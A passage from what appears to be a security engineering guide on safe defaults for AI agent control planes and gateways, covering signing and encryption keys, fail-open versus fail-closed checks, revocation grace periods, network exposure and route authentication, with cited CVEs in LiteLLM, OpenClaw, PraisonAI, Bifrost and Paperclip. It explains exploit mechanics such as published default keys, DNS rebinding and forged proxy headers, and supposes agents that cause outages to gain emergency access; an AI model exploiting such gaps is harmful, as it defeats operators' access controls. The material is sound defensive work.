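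Setup steps have two drawbacks. An automated installation has nobody to answer the questions, so it needs another way to supply the secret. If the setup page is on the network, the first person to open it becomes the administrator, and that person may not be the owner. The program can prevent this by requiring a one-time code that it prints on the machine where it runs.

For a signing key, the best default is probably to generate the key once and store it, and to refuse to start if the store is unavailable. This requires no work from the operator, works with replicas, and preserves the key across restarts. Refusing to start is better when operators already manage secrets in a dedicated system, because a generated key would only hide a configuration mistake.

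### Encryption keys need a different rule

Designs that generate a new secret are safe for signing keys because a signing key is replaceable. When the key changes, the service rejects tokens signed with the old one, so people and agents log in again and the service continues. For a planned change, the service can accept both keys until the old tokens expire. After a leak, it has to drop the old key at once, which also invalidates any forged tokens.

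An encryption key protects data that the service needs to read again. If the service encrypted the mail system's password with *K*, then *K′* can't decrypt it, and logging in again doesn't help. The operator has to restore the old key or enter every tool credential again. This is why LiteLLM tells operators not to change the salt key, which encrypts stored provider keys, after storing any credentials. LiteLLM does provide a guide for rotating its master key.

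If the encryption key is missing and the service has no stored credentials, nobody has created the key yet, and the service may generate one. If credentials are stored, someone has lost or misnamed the key, and the service must refuse to start. A replacement key could not decrypt the old credentials, and the service would encrypt new ones with the new key, making recovery harder. To detect a wrong key as well, the service can encrypt a known phrase on its first start and check at each later start that it can still decrypt it.

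To replace an encryption key safely, a service needs the old and new keys at the same time. It decrypts each credential with the old key, encrypts it with the new one, and discards the old key once every credential has been re-encrypted. Superset uses the same secret key to sign sessions and to encrypt stored database passwords, so operators who wanted to replace the published key also had to re-encrypt those passwords. Separate keys would have made the urgent repair much easier.

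Re-encryption doesn't help with credentials that an attacker has already read. Those have to change at the outside service that accepts them.

### Checking the value as well as its presence

Many unsafe installations pass a check for missing secrets because they do have a secret, such as LiteLLM's "sk-1234". Agnai, a self-hosted AI chat application, is another example. Its deployment file set a fixed administrator password and a public token-signing secret, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108753* (2026).

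At startup, OpenClaw's gateway also rejects blank tokens and passwords, the literal words "undefined" and "null", and the example placeholders from its own documentation. Some programs write "undefined" or "null" when they convert a missing value to text. A deployment script that fails to find a secret can therefore easily pass on the word "null", and a simple check would accept it as a password.

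OpenClaw is less strict about length. A separate audit command warns about secrets shorter than 24 characters, but the gateway still starts. That may be reasonable for a password that people type. A stricter rule makes sense for a signing key, because nobody types it and an attacker who has one valid token can test guesses offline, with no login page to slow them down. The standard for this kind of JWT requires a key of at least 32 bytes. PraisonAI's published string had 20, so it would have been too short even if it had been kept secret.

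The following check adds a length limit to OpenClaw's rules:

```
PLACEHOLDERS = every example secret from the documentation, deployment
               files and tests, past and present, in lower case

function require_signing_key(name):
    value = trim(read_setting(name))     # a missing setting reads as ""
    if value is "":
        refuse_to_start(name, "missing or blank")
    if lower(value) is "null", "undefined" or "none":
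        refuse_to_start(name, "not a real value")
    if lower(value) is in PLACEHOLDERS:
        refuse_to_start(name, "published example")
    if length_in_bytes(value) < 32:
        refuse_to_start(name, "too short")
    return value
```

The service checks for missing secrets before it opens a network port, and no other setting can turn the check off. The error message should include the setting's name but never its value, because error messages end up in logs.

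The placeholder list and the length limit catch different mistakes. Superset's second default, "CHANGE_ME_TO_A_COMPLEX_RANDOM_SECRET", has 36 characters, so only the list would stop it. The sample Docker and Kubernetes files in PraisonAI's documentation also contain readable placeholders, of 39 and 33 characters, and the program compares the key only with its one built-in default. Someone who copied either file without editing it would be running on a published key that both the old and the new guard accept.

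No check of this kind can prove that a secret is random. A 32-letter sentence from a famous book would pass. A key is certain to be random only if the program generates it, which is another reason to generate keys by default.

### Starting the package with nothing set

PraisonAI's tests could not have revealed its flaw, because they set the signing key explicitly. Tests often do this to keep values predictable, but it means they never run the program in the state a new operator gets. Researchers found that the fix was incomplete by installing the released package, clearing both variables, and checking which key it used.

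A project can run the same test before every release:

```
for each documented way to start the service:
    start it on a clean machine, with no settings and no saved data

    if it exits with an error before opening a port:
        pass
    otherwise, require that:
        a request with no credential fails
        a request with any published credential fails
        a token signed with any published key fails
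        a second clean installation has a different secret
```

PraisonAI 0.1.4 would have failed on the signed token, and LiteLLM versions before 1.82.0-stable would have failed on the request with no credential. The loop has to cover container images and deployment files as well as the package, because Superset's remaining default key was in its Docker Compose file.

The project should then repeat the test with the secret blank, set to "null", and set to each placeholder. It should also repeat the test with any environment setting left unset, set to "dev", and set to "prod". If the design stores a generated secret, the test should also restart the service and confirm that a token issued before the restart still works. Build machines often have secrets in their environment, so the test must clear those first, or an unsafe package could pass by inheriting one.

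## What should it do when a check cannot be completed while it is running?

A control plane that starts with good secrets can still have problems months later, when a service it depends on goes down. Suppose an agent asks to send an email while the service that lists revoked tokens is unreachable. The agent's token has a valid signature and has not expired, but the control plane can't check whether an administrator revoked it an hour ago.

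A check can end in permission, refusal, or no answer. Programmers often write checks that return only true or false, so an error handler has to deal with the third case. Whoever writes that handler decides whether the system fails open or closed, perhaps without realizing it.

If a check cannot be completed, the control plane should block the action by default, as it would after a refusal, but return a different error. Web services already use 401 and 403 for a rejected credential or request, and 503 for a service that is temporarily unavailable. An agent can wait and retry after a 503 but should stop after a 403. If the control plane sends 403 in both cases, a five-minute database fault looks like a mass revocation, and administrators may start replacing working credentials.

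### Which checks can fail to finish

To approve one request, a control plane may need an *identity provider*, which logs users in and issues their tokens, and a *policy engine*, which decides whether the rules permit an action. It may also need a list of revoked tokens and a store of secrets.

| What goes wrong | What the control plane still has | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| The identity provider and its list of public keys are unreachable | The keys it fetched earlier | Use those keys for a limited time, and refuse tokens signed with any other key |
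| The revocation service is down | The last list it fetched | Use that list for a limited time, then refuse |
| The policy engine times out | Perhaps a recent decision | Refuse, unless the recent decision covers exactly this action |
| A reference to a stored secret does not resolve | The reference, but no secret | Refuse, and do not try another credential |
| The token is of no recognized type | A string that somebody sent | Refuse |

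An old key list or revocation list was correct when the control plane fetched it, so designers can reasonably debate how long to rely on it. But nobody has ever verified an unrecognized token, so accepting one for even a minute means trusting an unknown caller.

### How LiteLLM let in tokens it had rejected

LiteLLM made this mistake with unrecognized tokens (CVE-2026-59822). Its MCP endpoint accepted two kinds of bearer token in the same request header: LiteLLM's own virtual keys, and OAuth tokens from outside providers such as GitHub or Atlassian, which LiteLLM was supposed to forward to the MCP server behind it.

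LiteLLM first checked every token as a virtual key. A GitHub token always fails that check, so the developers couldn't reject every token that failed it. Instead, the code caught the rejection, created an empty user identity, and let the request continue. Shriki explains that the code did nothing to distinguish a real OAuth token from a meaningless string. It did stop the request on other kinds of error, so a token that LiteLLM had rejected could get further than one it had failed to check.

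The flaw gave the caller access to MCP servers that the operator had opened to all keys, because LiteLLM treated the empty identity as another user. It did not make the caller an administrator. LiteLLM's documentation recommended that setting for low-risk tools such as internal knowledge bases and calendars, and an operator who followed the advice presumably meant to give access only to people with a key. A stranger could both list and call the tools, and could run database queries if one of the tools allowed them.

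LiteLLM version 1.84.0 fixed the flaw. According to the security company Corgea, LiteLLM now identifies which MCP servers a request is for before it forwards a token it has rejected. It forwards the token only if the operator has configured all of those servers for OAuth. It refuses if it can't identify the servers or if any of them uses another method. The fix came with tests for each of these cases.

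The repaired gateway still relies on the MCP server to check the forwarded token, so a server marked as OAuth by the operator would remain open if it ignored its tokens. A cleaner design would put the two kinds of token in separate headers, so that the gateway would not have to determine which kind it had received and would always reject a request with a bad virtual key.

Expert Insights dates the fix to April 2026. Wiz's decoys recorded attacks ten weeks later, on July 7. NVD's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, gives a publication date of July 8 and GitHub's severity rating of 8.8 out of 10. An operator who waited for this official listing would therefore have upgraded after attacks had begun. Some of the attackers' tokens were only one character long, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*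 (2026).

On September 2, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and CyberExperts reports that US federal agencies had until September 16 to deal with it. For operators who can't upgrade at once, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026) recommends turning off the MCP routes or blocking them at a proxy in front of LiteLLM.

### When a secret reference does not resolve

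Many operators keep secrets in a separate store and put only references to them in configuration files. When the program looks up a secret, the lookup can fail because the store is down or someone has renamed the secret.

In OpenClaw, a program on the same machine as the gateway normally connects with the gateway's own token or password. If the operator has set neither, the program may fall back to the credential configured for a remote gateway. If the operator has set one as a reference that doesn't resolve, the program gets an error and does not use the remote credential.

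The control plane should treat a setting the operator left empty differently from a broken one, although careless code easily treats both as "no value". The documented design includes a fallback for an empty setting. But if the reference is broken, the operator chose a particular credential, and substituting another would hide the fault and could send a secret to a service that was never supposed to receive it.

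The same rule should apply to tool credentials. Suppose an agent uses a mail credential that can only read one shared inbox, and the control plane can't retrieve that credential. If the control plane also holds an administrator's mail credential, using it instead would keep the agent working but also give the agent access to every mailbox in the company.

### The case for letting requests through

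Refusing requests whenever a check is incomplete makes the control plane less available. Suppose each request needs an identity provider, a revocation service, a policy engine and a secret store, each of which works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others. All four are working 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% of the time, so a control plane that always fails closed will be unavailable for about 35 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours if it depended on only one of them.

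During those hours, every agent stops at once. A company whose agents hold their own copies of the tool credentials has no such common point of failure. Some agents will stop halfway through a task, perhaps after paying an invoice but before recording the payment. If the policy engine takes the agents down twice in a month, the operator may switch it off, which is much less safe than tolerating a short outage.

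LiteLLM had such an incident in April 2026. When a customer's database stopped responding, the gateway's attempt to reconnect froze the whole program, typically for 30 to 120 seconds. Kubernetes, the system running the gateway, got no response to its health checks and killed the program, so a brief database fault became a complete outage. The incident shows how easily an outage can spread, but it is weak evidence for skipping checks because the cause was a programming error.

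LiteLLM's engineers also found that a slow service is harder to handle than one that is down. When Redis, the data store that LiteLLM uses for rate limits and cached lookups, is completely down, the gateway can switch to the main database immediately. The outages happened when Redis still accepted connections but each operation took 20 to 30 seconds to time out. Every check therefore needs a short time limit, after which the control plane treats it as unanswered.

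These drawbacks are a good reason to let agents continue work that the control plane has already approved, but a much weaker reason to accept callers nobody has ever verified. Accepting such callers during an outage also gives attackers a reason to cause one.

LiteLLM has an optional setting, `allow_requests_on_db_unavailable`, that lets a request through when the gateway can't reach the database to check the caller. LiteLLM's *Production Best Practices* says the request gets the identity of an ordinary user, "never admin", and that the gateway still refuses the request if the database responds but the query fails. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) found that in version 1.82.3 the identity assigned was an administrator's, and that an outsider could cause the outage that triggered the fallback. LiteLLM has since fixed this.

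Even with the limited identity, the gateway can't distinguish a real key from an invented one while the database is unreachable. A key that an administrator revoked that morning would probably work again until the outage ends. LiteLLM tells operators to use the setting only on a private network that the public internet cannot reach. That keeps out most strangers but doesn't help against a misbehaving agent already inside. With the setting on, the gateway's readiness check keeps reporting success during an outage, so the operator needs a separate alarm for the database.

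### How Kubernetes and Envoy expose the choice

Older infrastructure faced the same problem and put the decision in the configuration, where an operator can see it:

```
failurePolicy: Fail           # Kubernetes admission webhook
failure_mode_allow: false     # Envoy external authorization
```

Before Kubernetes accepts a change, it can ask an outside service, called an *admission webhook*, to approve it. If the webhook returns an error or takes too long (ten seconds by default), Kubernetes rejects the change under `failurePolicy: Fail` and accepts it under `Ignore`. An early version of the interface used `Ignore` by default, and the current one uses `Fail`.

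Envoy, a proxy that many companies put in front of their services, can ask an external service to authorize each request. By default, it refuses the request if that service is unreachable or returns a server error. If an operator sets `failure_mode_allow` to true, Envoy lets these requests through unchecked, and the operator can also have it add a header to each one. The receiving service can then treat those requests with more caution, and an investigator can find them later.

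Neither setting lets through a request that the webhook or the authorization service has rejected, whatever the operator has chosen. LiteLLM's MCP fallback did override a refusal, and it had no setting of its own, so an operator could not have discovered it by reading the configuration file.

### Cached decisions and read-only operation

A control plane can keep working through a short outage by caching recent decisions. LiteLLM does this with virtual keys. If a key is cached when the database goes down, LiteLLM keeps accepting it until the cached entry expires, which takes 60 seconds by default. The cache does not cover new or invented keys.

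The control plane has to store each decision under everything the decision depended on. If it records only that an agent was allowed to use the mail system, permission to read a message could be reused to send one. LiteLLM made a similar mistake with identities. PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Token Collision Weakens Authentication (CVE-2026-35030)* explains that LiteLLM cached user details under only the first 20 characters of a token. A JWT starts with its header, so tokens signed by the same method often share those characters, and one caller could inherit another's identity. Version 1.83.0 fixed the flaw, which LiteLLM says affected only installations with JWT authentication turned on. Storing the entry under a hash of the whole token avoids the problem.

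The control plane could also allow only reading while a check is unavailable. An agent could still look up documents but could not send mail, delete files or change settings, so most of what it did during the outage would be reversible. However, an agent under an attacker's control can do great harm by reading, because a leak cannot be reversed. Read-only operation is therefore safest for agents that the control plane verified shortly before the outage.

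The control plane also needs to know which tools only read data. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only, but under the specification, the label is a hint that applications should not trust unless they trust the server. It is better for the administrator to keep the list of permitted tools, or for the outside service to enforce read-only access through a credential that can't write.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

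Suppose each verifier fetches the list of revoked tokens every *P* minutes. If a fetch fails, the verifier keeps using its old list for a grace period of *G* minutes, then refuses all tokens until a fetch succeeds.

In the worst case, an administrator revokes a token just after a fetch. The verifier doesn't learn of this for *P* minutes, when the next fetch is due. If the revocation service goes down in the meantime, that fetch fails and the verifier continues with the old list for another *G* minutes. The token might also expire on its own first. If it had *L* minutes left when the administrator revoked it, it works for at most

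min(*L*, *P* + *G*) minutes.

With *L* = 60, *P* = 1 and *G* = 10, the limit is 11 minutes. Without an outage, it would be one minute. A verifier that ignored failed fetches indefinitely would accept the token for the full 60 minutes.

The table shows what a thief could do with a revoked token for different values of *G*, keeping *L* = 60 and *P* = 1. The figures are for a thief who acts as fast as the AI agent that attacked Amazon's decoy, about 7.4 actions a minute.

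| Grace period *G* | Longest use of a revoked token | Actions in that time | How long a 30-minute outage stops the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1 minute | 7 | About 30 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 30 | About 27 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 81 | About 20 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 31 minutes | 229 | Hardly at all |
| 59 minutes or more | 60 minutes | 444 | Not at all |

A longer grace period *G* helps in every outage and does harm only if someone is misusing a revoked token during one. An attacker who can block the verifier's connection to the revocation service can make the outage and the misuse coincide, so it is right to plan for that worst case, even though the two would rarely coincide by chance.

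Much of the benefit of a grace period comes from its first few minutes. LiteLLM's database freezes typically lasted two minutes or less, so a three-minute grace period would cover them, and a revoked token would work for at most four minutes. Operators can check how long their own outages have lasted and set *G* slightly above the usual length. They can also set *G* by action, with ten minutes for reading documents and zero for sending payments.

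Shorter-lived tokens also limit the damage. If tokens last five minutes, neither *L* nor the result can exceed five minutes, however large *G* is. But every agent needs a new token every five minutes, so an outage of the service that issues them stops all the agents within five minutes.

The formula covers only the token. It doesn't stop a task that a tool has already started or withdraw a tool credential that the agent has obtained for itself. The formula also depends on how the program counts *G*. Some programs measure the age of the list from the last successful fetch. If they refuse once the list is *G* minutes old, and *G* is at least *P*, the limit is min(*L*, *G*).

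### Emergency access

When the grace period ends, the agents stop, but an administrator may still have to log in to repair the system. They can't do that if their login depends on the identity provider that has just failed. Kubernetes has a well-known version of this problem. If a webhook with the `Fail` policy has to approve every new program and then crashes, Kubernetes may be unable to restart it because the webhook isn't running to approve its own replacement. The usual precaution is to exempt the webhook's own part of the system from the check.

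For people, the equivalent is an emergency credential that works without the failed services. LiteLLM's master key can serve as one because it works while the database is down. It is a poor choice for routine emergencies because it gives full rights, does not expire, and may be shared by several people, in which case the log can't show who used it.

A better emergency credential belongs to one named person, permits only the repairs that an outage is likely to require, and expires after an hour or so. Each use should immediately alert someone else and be recorded in a log outside the control plane, because the control plane's own database may have failed. Administrators should replace the credential after each use and practice using it a few times a year, or they may discover during an outage that it no longer works. No agent should be able to obtain it or request its use, because the agent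 could then gain emergency access by waiting for an outage or causing one.

Emergency settings need the same care, because people forget to turn them off. OpenClaw has one that permits unencrypted connections to certain private addresses. Operators can set it only in the connecting program's environment, not in the configuration file, so copying that file to another machine doesn't copy the exception. Another emergency setting used to turn off device checks for OpenClaw's browser interface. It now does nothing, and OpenClaw's repair command deletes it from old configuration files.

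## Who should be able to reach the control plane by default?

An attacker has to connect to a control plane before trying a default key or exploiting a missing check. On a new installation, only programs on the same machine should be able to connect, and even they should need a credential. The operator should have to set up authentication before giving other machines access.

### Listening addresses

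A computer usually has several network addresses, and a program can accept connections on some or all of them. OpenClaw's `bind` setting controls which ones it uses, and the default is loopback.

| Listening address | Who can connect | What OpenClaw requires |
|---|---|---|
| Loopback (127.0.0.1) | Programs on the same machine | A token or password, unless the operator deliberately turns authentication off |
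| One private address, for example on a company VPN | Devices on that network | Authentication |
| All interfaces (0.0.0.0) | Anyone who can reach any of the machine's addresses | Authentication |

The risk of listening on all interfaces depends on the network. On a laptop behind a home router, this setting usually exposes the control plane to the other devices in the house. The same setting can expose it to the whole internet if it runs on a rented cloud server with a public address.

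Other projects have adopted the same rule. The mcp-router program, which puts several MCP servers behind one address, used to listen on all interfaces and require a token only if the operator asked for one. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-81094* (2026), version 0.6.3 listens on loopback by default and refuses to start on any other address without a token. The rule takes only a few lines:

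```
address = read_setting("listen_address"), or "127.0.0.1" if unset

if address is not "127.0.0.1" or "::1", and authentication is not configured:
    refuse_to_start("other machines could connect; set a token first")

open_port(address)
```

The code lists the addresses that count as loopback (::1 is the IPv6 version) and treats all others as reachable from beyond the local machine. OpenClaw's browser-extension component once mistakenly classed 0.0.0.0 as loopback, so it could open a port to every network (GitLab, *CVE-2026-28395*, 2026).

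### What went wrong with OpenClaw in early 2026

In January 2026, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet (MITRE, 2026). Accounts of the cause differ. Techzine reports that OpenClaw listened on all network interfaces by default, which the security company SecurityScorecard criticized. Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* says that the software was "not designed to be exposed by default". Bitdefender blames OpenClaw's trust in local connections, combined with proxies that made some internet connections look local.

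These accounts may describe different versions of the program or ways of installing it, and it isn't clear how many of the exposed systems each account explains. OpenClaw's current rules address both causes. They require authentication if the program listens for connections from beyond the local machine, and they no longer treat a connection as local if it shows signs of having come through a proxy.

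### Containers and published ports

A container has its own loopback address, separate from that of the *host*, the machine it runs on. If a gateway listens only on loopback inside the container, the host can't reach it through the container's ordinary network. Gateways packaged as container images therefore often listen on all interfaces, and the operator *publishes* a port, which forwards connections from the host to the container. Docker, a widely used container program, publishes a port on all of the host's addresses unless the operator specifies an address.

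Packaging can undo a good default, as it does in Bifrost, an open-source model gateway. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026), the ordinary program offers its management interface only on loopback, while the official Docker image offers it on all network interfaces. An operator who switches from the program to the Docker image and publishes the port may expose the management interface without changing any Bifrost setting.

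A host firewall may not help either. OpenClaw warns that traffic to published ports passes through Docker's forwarding rules as well as the host's ordinary rules for incoming connections. Blocking the port only in the ordinary rules may therefore leave it open. OpenClaw recommends putting the restrictions in `DOCKER-USER`, a rule set that applies before Docker's own rules, and adding a matching set for IPv6.

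The safer default is for the documented command and the sample deployment file to publish the port only on the host's loopback address:

```
-p 127.0.0.1:18789:18789
```

A gateway running in a container can't detect how the operator published its port, so it should require authentication whenever it listens beyond the container's own loopback. According to the OpenClaw gateway reference, a gateway set to loopback in a container is unreachable through a published port until the operator changes `bind` or lets the container share the host's network. A beginner who publishes the port without making either change gets a connection error instead of accidentally exposing the server to the public.

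### Reverse proxies that make strangers look local

A *reverse proxy* is a program such as nginx that accepts connections from outside, usually handles encryption, and passes the requests to a service behind it. If both run on the same machine, every request the proxy forwards appears to come from 127.0.0.1, wherever the caller is.

OpenClaw used to approve local connections automatically. According to ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities*, this let outsiders skip authentication when the gateway was behind such a proxy. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) explains that a component that receives messages from BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage, also accepted any request from loopback without a password, even if the operator had set one.

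Proxies normally report the caller's real address in a header called `X-Forwarded-For`. The service can't trust this header on its own, because any caller can set it. OpenClaw now has the operator list the addresses of trusted proxies. If a request carries proxy headers but comes from an unlisted address, the gateway doesn't treat it as local, and it rejects the request if authentication is off. The proxy must also overwrite any `X-Forwarded-For` header that the caller sent, because adding to it would leave any false address in place.

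With token or password authentication, OpenClaw also refuses requests from an unlisted proxy on the same machine, even if the token is correct. OpenClaw never locks out loopback callers for wrong guesses, so that a local user can't lose access. If it accepted these proxy requests, remote callers could look local and escape the lockout too.

Trusting a local proxy by its address can also let other programs on the same machine impersonate users. OpenClaw has a mode in which the proxy logs users in and passes their names in a header. An operator with a proxy on the same machine had to list 127.0.0.1 as trusted, so any other program there could send the header and claim to be any user. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832*, version 2026.5.18 refuses such headers from loopback unless the operator explicitly allows them. Operators who allow them should also require something that another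 local program can't easily forge, such as a signed statement from the proxy.

The simplest default that avoids all these problems is to require a credential from every caller, local or not. A service can still use the caller's address for decisions such as whether to show a setup page, but the address shouldn't replace the credential.

### Web pages that reach local services

Even with no proxy and no published port, a browser on the same machine can connect to loopback, and it runs code from every website its user visits. Browsers normally stop one site's scripts from reading another site's responses, but they identify a site by its host name, port and protocol, not by its IP address. In *DNS rebinding*, an attacker who controls a host name points it to 127.0.0.1 after the page has loaded. The browser then sends the page's requests to the local service and lets the page read the responses,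 because it still treats them as coming from the attacker's site.

This attack worked on Paperclip, an open-source control plane for organizing agents into simulated companies. Paperclip's *Deployment Modes* describes the default mode, `local_trusted`, as a no-login mode for a single local user. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in this mode, Paperclip treated every request that arrived over loopback as coming from an administrator. A web page could therefore import an agent whose configuration contained a command, and Paperclip would run the command on the developer's machine.

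The fix is to check the `Host` header, which contains the host name from the URL the browser requested. A page's scripts can't change this header, so after rebinding it still contains the attacker's host name. Paperclip 0.3.1 added this check in local mode. Version 0.56.0 of mcp-go, a library for building MCP servers, also added it and now rejects loopback requests with a non-loopback host in the header, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-81092*.

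The host name check needs to be on by default. tiger-gh-mcp-server, an MCP server for GitHub, used a library that offered a list of permitted host names but never turned it on. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81100* (2026) notes that updating the library alone would not have fixed the flaw. Requiring a token on loopback is a useful second defense, because the browser won't give a page on the attacker's site a token it saved for localhost.

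### Deployment files that create a public address

Kubernetes operators often install software with a *Helm chart*, a package of deployment files with default settings. A chart can give the program a public address through the cloud provider, exposing it to the internet even if it was meant for a private network.

Microsoft found that Mage AI's unauthenticated interface, mentioned earlier, had ended up on the internet this way. The official chart created a public load balancer for it, and strangers' commands ran under a service account that effectively had administrator rights over the whole Kubernetes cluster. An operator who followed the official instructions therefore gave strangers control of every program in the cluster, including those unrelated to Mage AI. Microsoft doesn't say whether the repaired chart still creates a public address.

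A chart should create an address that works only inside the cluster, which is also the Kubernetes default. An operator who wants a public address should have to request it explicitly, and installation should fail if authentication is off. The chart should also give the service account only the rights the program needs, since a public address is much less dangerous if the program behind it can't take over the cluster.

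By default, two other products in Microsoft's report, kagent and AutoGen Studio, are not public but have no authentication. Kagent runs agents on Kubernetes, and AutoGen Studio is Microsoft's own tool for building agent workflows.

| Product, as installed by default | Who can reach it | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Mage AI, old Helm chart | The internet | None |
| Bifrost, Docker image | Anyone who can reach the port, once published | None for management |
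| Bifrost, ordinary program | The same machine, for management | None for management |
| kagent, Helm chart | Not public | None |
| Paperclip, `local_trusted` mode | The same machine | None |
| OpenClaw, after its setup wizard | The same machine | Token |

In every row except the first and last, a single change to the network could leave the service open. The person who makes that change often manages the network and has never read the product's documentation.

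### Checks that never refuse anyone

The second barrier is authentication inside the service, which Microsoft recommends for internal services too. But having a check or setting in the code doesn't prove that it can block anyone.

The older PraisonAI server that a scanner probed within four hours of the advisory (CVE-2026-44338) called a check on both of its protected routes. A *route* is an address within a service, such as `/agents`, with the code that answers requests to it. OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026) explains that the source code fixed authentication to "off", which made the check approve everyone. The server also listened on all interfaces when started directly. A stranger could list the agents and run the operator's workflow, but could not change the workflow because the server ignored the text of submitted messages. The harm depended on what the workflow did, but a stranger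 could at least run up the operator's model bill.

Version 4.6.34 fixed that server. PraisonAI also had a deployment command that generated new servers, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026) reports that it kept generating them without authentication until version 4.6.40. The command's default address was loopback, but the recommended sample configuration changed this to all interfaces, so an operator who copied the sample had neither authentication nor the loopback restriction.

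The first advisory described a newer command, `serve agents`, as safer because it listened on loopback and supported an `--api-key` option. The loopback default did protect people, but according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55538*, the program read the key from the command line and never checked it, so requests with no key or a wrong key still ran the agents. This was most dangerous for operators who opened the server to other machines because they thought the key would protect it. Version 4.6.58 enforces the key.

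Another PraisonAI component accepted an `auth_token` setting and never checked it. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55528* adds that the server's information page displayed the token as three asterisks, which would have suggested to an operator that it was in use. Operators could not have discovered either flaw by reading the configuration. They would have had to send a request without the credential and see whether it failed.

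### Protecting every route unless it is marked public

In the `serve agents` program, the developers had attached a working token check to another group of routes but not to the ones that ran agents. This is a common result of protecting routes one by one. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026) describes the same pattern in Paperclip, where developers had to add authorization to each route and forgot several. Strangers could read data about agents' work, documentation of their skills, and details of the deployment.

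Suppose a control plane has 200 routes that need protection, and developers forget the check on 1% of them, independently. We would expect two open routes, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If every route instead requires a login unless a developer marks it public, the same rate of forgetting among routes that should be public leaves a few of them closed. Somebody soon complains that the login page doesn't load, and a developer fixes it. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults, applied to routes:

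```
routes = new_router(check = require_login)       # covers every route

routes.add("/login",  log_in,        public = true)
routes.add("/health", health_status, public = true)
routes.add("/config", change_config)             # needs a login
```

A few routes have to be public. Monitoring systems need a health check, and users need to reach the login page before they have logged in. Some routes that receive messages from outside services check a signature instead of requiring a login. These exceptions should be on one list that a reviewer can read in a minute. A public health check should report little more than whether the service is running.

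According to Bifrost's *Setting up auth*, once an operator enables authentication, a handful of management routes remain public, including the health check and the login, and the others require a credential. Model requests have a separate setting. Management authentication is off by default, so a new installation doesn't have this protection.

That default made CVE-2026-90898 possible. Bifrost can start a local MCP server by running a command, which is a legitimate feature for an administrator. With authentication off, anyone who could reach the management interface could make it run any command. The gateway stores provider keys, so an attacker could get those too. Version 2.1.0 refuses this particular request from unauthenticated callers, even when authentication is off.

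Bifrost now applies the same treatment to other sensitive actions, such as changing the address to which it sends a provider's key. This helps, but it again relies on developers to remember each dangerous action. Version 2.0.0 had blocked a similar attack through plugins but not the one through MCP servers. Turning authentication on by default would have stopped both.

A login requirement also doesn't help much if anyone can create an account. In Paperclip's authenticated modes, a stranger could register without verifying an email address and then approve their own request for an API key with high-level rights (CVE-2026-41679). Although only an administrator could create a company directly, the key let the stranger import one, including agents that could run commands. Version 2026.416.0 requires administrator rights for both. Registration should be closed by default, with the first administrator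 inviting everyone else.

### When the check and the router disagree

Denying every route by default can still fail if the program checks a different route from the one it runs. LiteLLM had this problem because of a flaw in the Python web library Starlette (CVE-2026-48710).

LiteLLM used a request's path to decide whether the request needed a credential. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) explains that this check took the path from a URL that Starlette had rebuilt using the caller's `Host` header, while the code that chose which function to run used the real path. A caller could send a malformed header to make the two paths differ, so that the check approved a harmless route and LiteLLM then ran a protected management function.

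According to GitLab's record, the flaw has the highest possible severity, but most deployments were not affected because many proxies and load balancers reject or correct a strange `Host` header. Those operators were protected by a proxy or load balancer in front of LiteLLM that they may have installed for another reason. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0 and later further hardened its path handling. OSV's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026) reports that Starlette 1.0.1 validates the header itself. This also protects other programs built on Starlette.

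Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-43329* recommends attaching authentication to the routes instead of handling it in code that examines the path. The program then can't check one route and run another, because the check belongs to the function it is about to run. But developers who attach it to each route by hand will eventually forget one, as PraisonAI's did. Attaching it to the whole router, as in the code above, avoids both problems, provided that public routes are marked on the routes themselves and not in a separate list of paths.

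### Keeping setup short

The usual objection to strict defaults is that they drive beginners away. Someone trying a gateway on a laptop wants a model response within five minutes, and a login page seems pointless when nobody else can connect. Bifrost's *Security best practices* calls open access before the first administrator exists "intentional, zero-config UX for a fresh local instance".

The objection is right that extra steps are a burden, but software can do most of them. OpenClaw's wizard generates a token. New devices also have to *pair* with the gateway by registering a cryptographic key, and OpenClaw approves this automatically for a direct connection over loopback. Connections from other machines need approval. For some of these, the gateway can save the owner a step without automatically approving every device on the network. It logs in to the new device over SSH, a standard for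 secure remote access, and approves it only if it finds the matching key there.

Creating the first administrator is harder because no account exists yet to approve it. When an operator moves Paperclip from local mode to an authenticated mode, it prints a one-time link, and a signed-in user who opens the link becomes the administrator. Since version 2.0.0-prerelease3, Bifrost has required a setup token that the operator chooses in advance. The printed link requires no preparation but may end up in stored logs. Bifrost never logs its token, and all copies of the gateway can use the same one. The printed link seems better for a beginner with one machine, while the chosen token seems better for a company that runs several copies.

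A strict default is also harder to introduce later. Bifrost now turns on authentication for model requests when an operator creates the first administrator. Existing installations keep their old setting because requiring authentication would break applications that have no credential, a problem new installations don't have.

Automatic approval over loopback doesn't keep out an agent that can run shell commands on the gateway's machine, because the agent can connect over loopback just as its owner can. Requiring a token helps only if the agent can't read it. Operators can turn off OpenClaw's automatic approval, but it is better to run such agents in a sandbox or on another machine, where they can't reach the token or the gateway's management functions.

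### Two tests of a default installation

The first test is a port scan from outside:

```
for each documented way to install (package, container, Helm chart):
    install it on a clean machine or cluster, using the example settings
    from another machine, scan all 65,535 TCP ports, over IPv4 and IPv6
    fail if any port is open that the installation guide does not list
```

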